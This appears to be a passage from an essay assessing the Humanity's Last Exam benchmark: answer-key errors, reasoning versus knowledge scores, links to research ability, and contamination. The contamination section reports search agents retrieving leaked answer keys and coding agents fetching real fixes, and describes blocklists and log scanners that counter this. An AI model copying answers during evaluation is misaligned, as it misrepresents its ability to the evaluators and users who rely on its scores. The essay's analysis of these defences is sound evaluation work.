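Phan and colleagues have always been fairly modest about what HLE can prove. They limit their claim to closed questions, excluding independent research, and say that high accuracy alone would not suggest artificial general intelligence. They did call HLE the final academic benchmark of its kind in the preprint, but the *Nature* version has a plainer title, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

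"Expert-level" is hard to interpret on HLE because the standard is the exam's answer key, which gives the experts who wrote the questions a score of 100% by definition. No one person could come close to that across more than a hundred subjects. GPQA Diamond has a human score for comparison, with experts who hold doctorates getting about 65% of its questions right. A model that scores 68% on HLE almost certainly knows more across the whole exam than any individual, but a specialist may still beat it easily on questions in their own field.

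Errors in the answer key also limit how high a model can score. If the 15% of answers that experts disputed in the organisers' audit were all wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%, and 74.2% would be about seven-eighths of the maximum. The organisers describe HLE-Rolling as a replacement for the original exam once models reach its noise ceiling.

A high score also does not guarantee that a model can be trusted with easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right in single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across groups of four related prompts.

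Much of that drop comes from requiring all four answers to be right. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all four will be right only 89% of the time. But a high HLE score doesn't let us assume that a model can do easy work, as it would with a person. Someone who could answer most of HLE would rarely miscount mugs. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which most of HLE doesn't test.

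Evaluators also usually run HLE only once per model. A single run doesn't show whether a model always solves the same 68% of questions or has a 68% chance of solving each one. Someone who relies on the answers would much prefer the first kind of model, because its failures would be predictable.

### Obscure facts and trick wording

A common complaint about HLE is that it mainly tests memory. The hummingbird question, for example, asks how many tendons a small bone supports, and a model that hasn't learned the number from an anatomical source is unlikely to work it out by thinking longer. If many questions are like this, a gain on HLE would be poor evidence that a new method improves reasoning.

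Scale AI announced HLE as a test of both expert-level reasoning and knowledge, which is why the exam puts particular emphasis on advanced mathematics problems. Until recently, readers couldn't separate performance on reasoning from performance on knowledge. HLE-Diamond makes this possible by splitting its questions evenly between the two, and Artificial Analysis reports both halves for its two leading models.

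| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

Claude's entire lead comes from the knowledge questions, where it answered 40 more of the 500 correctly, an advantage of 8 points. That is about 2.5 standard errors even without a question-by-question comparison, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The two models are level on reasoning, so the overall scores are not evidence that Claude is the better reasoner, at least on these questions.

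The complaint is partly right, because half of the marks are for knowledge and that half determines which of these two models comes first. But both models do much better on the reasoning half, so the results aren't evidence that models get high scores mainly by remembering obscure facts. We also can't conclude that models reason better than they remember, because nobody has established that the two halves are equally hard for people.

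The "reasoning" and "knowledge" labels in the table are also only approximate. A mathematics problem can depend on a little-known theorem, and an anatomy question may need some inference. Repeating the test with web search and reporting each half separately would be one way to check the labels. If they are sound, search should help far more with the knowledge questions. A paper on a reasoning method should report the reasoning half in any case, since a gain that appears only on the knowledge half would need an explanation other than better reasoning.

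This split doesn't address the complaint about trick wording. Adversarial filtering keeps any question that models get wrong, whether because the question is deep or because its wording is misleading. The disputed question about speculative decoding has a clear textbook answer, but a hidden assumption leads to a different one. Most definitions would still count it as a reasoning question.

To find out how common such questions are, experts could state each hidden assumption without changing the answer, and evaluators could then run the models again. A sharp rise in scores would show that the wording had been the obstacle. The repairs in HLE-Verified can't provide this evidence because they combined clearer wording with corrected answers.

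### Finding the answers online

HLE's questions and answers are public, so a model with web search may find the answers online. For *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), researchers at Scale AI ran search agents on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA and read the logs. On about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset, with the answers, on Hugging Face. After the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. The paper's conference version mentions a difference of up to 20% on HLE.

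The effect on a total score is small. Three percent of HLE is 75 questions, so a 20-point drop in accuracy on those would mean 15 fewer correct answers, or 0.6 points on the whole exam. The drop was probably modest because the agents could answer many of the affected questions anyway and some answers were still available elsewhere. The team's further experiments suggested that Hugging Face may not have been the only source.

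The 3% may not hold for a 2026 model and shouldn't be applied to one without checking. More copies of the questions are online now, along with papers and blog posts that discuss them, and the agents search much more persistently. Two models in Liu and Han's coding tests, for example, usually fetched the real fix when they had internet access. But for leaked answers to account for 10 of Fable 5.2's 74.2 points, the model would have needed to copy answers to at least 250 questions that it would otherwise have missed, and this copying would be visible in the logs.

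Blocklists are one of several ways evaluators in 2026 deal with the problem. A reader in Hacker News' *System Card* thread noticed that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 ends with a blocklist used for HLE, which includes a link to Hacker News. A blocklist has to be that thorough because a single discussion thread can give away an answer. It also goes out of date as soon as someone publishes a new page about the exam.

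Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond without tools, so models cannot use search. Artificial Analysis also uses a scanner on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 that checks the record of each attempt and gives a score of zero if the agent looked up the solution. Such a scanner could catch leaks that a blocklist misses, and evaluators could use both on HLE.

Models can have good reason to search. A researcher with a question about hummingbird anatomy would look it up, and a model that finds the right paper and reads it correctly has done something useful. But a score alone doesn't show whether the model did this or copied from the answer key.

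The organisers tried to limit even honest searching. In spring 2025 they used GPT-4o's search models and Perplexity's Sonar to identify questions that a model answered correctly with search and wrongly without it, then removed those that a person could easily find on the web. Current models can find answers that those models could not, so a high score with tools now reflects research in the literature more, and the model's own knowledge less, than the organisers intended.

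Even with search turned off, a model may have seen the questions in training, because they have been public since 2025. HLE's private questions could reveal this contamination, but Phan and colleagues say they do not currently report scores on those questions.

### From exam questions to research

Every HLE question has an answer that its author already knew. Research usually starts without a known answer, and much of the work is choosing a question, noticing that an approach has failed, and deciding what would count as evidence. Critics therefore doubt that exam scores predict research ability.

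The Intelligence Index allows a small comparison between HLE-Diamond and two benchmarks based on research, Terminal-Bench-Science (70 tasks taken from scientific practice) and CritPt's 40-problem hard subset. Three models have published scores on all three benchmarks.

| Model | HLE-Diamond | Terminal-Bench-Science | CritPt, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 63% | 72% |
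| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 37% | 34% | 45% |

HLE-Diamond correctly places Kimi far behind the other two models, but this is weak support for the exam because almost any broad test would do the same. GPT trails the other leading model on HLE-Diamond but beats it on both research benchmarks. Its lead is about three tasks on Terminal-Bench-Science, which chance could easily explain, and between four and five problems on CritPt, which chance might explain. The safest reading is that a 4-point gap on HLE-Diamond gives no useful guidance on which model to choose for research.

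The two research benchmarks also allow tools, while HLE-Diamond doesn't, so some of the difference may reflect skill with tools. Both have known answers or tests that determine whether the agent succeeded. They are closer to a scientist's work than HLE is, but they still don't test the ability to choose a problem.

#### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems avoid this weakness because they have no answer key to copy or memorise. AI made notable progress on them in 2026. Kelly and colleagues cite formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They also cite a 2026 report that the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

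Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. These results are new research by a model that scored 74.2% on HLE. Anthropic says the model also took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, which shows a different skill because the proof was already known.

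These results show that AI can do research in mathematics and theoretical physics, but they don't show that HLE scores predicted this. While AI was solving open problems in physics that autumn, the best score on HLE-Diamond without tools was 68%, and GPT-6 Astra missed half of the knowledge questions. A model's wrong answers on HLE are therefore poor evidence that it can't do research.

HLE gives a model one attempt per question and averages the results, but a system working on an open problem can make thousands of attempts. One correct proof is enough, because the proof checker identifies it. This is close to pass@k with a real oracle. A system could therefore prove a major theorem even with a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

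Proof checkers exist for mathematics and for the parts of other sciences that reduce to it. But a biologist who receives a thousand proposed explanations from a model has to test them in the laboratory, so the average quality of the proposals matters much more than in mathematics. HLE's one-attempt score may be the more relevant figure for biology, although the exam's biology questions don't test whether a model can design an experiment.

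### What each kind of result supports

| Result | What a reader can conclude | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full exam without tools, on the organisers' leaderboard | How far models have progressed on the same closed questions since 2025 | How close they are to human experts |
| Text-only questions without tools | Which model answers more of them, if the grader and treatment of refusals match | Any comparison with a score on the full exam |
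| HLE-Diamond, overall | Which model does better on this set, if the gap is larger than about 4 points | Progress since 2025; which model reasons better |
| HLE-Diamond, reasoning half | Whether a new method helps with hard problems that have known answers | Whether it helps with open ones |
| HLE-Diamond, knowledge half | How much specialist knowledge a model can use without looking it up | Whether it reasons well |
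| HLE-Rolling | Which model does better on one dated version | Any trend across versions |
| With search, and with a blocklist or checked logs | How well a model and its tools answer expert questions together | What the model can do alone |
| With search and no such checks | That the system can produce the expected answers by some route | Whether it found evidence or the answer key |
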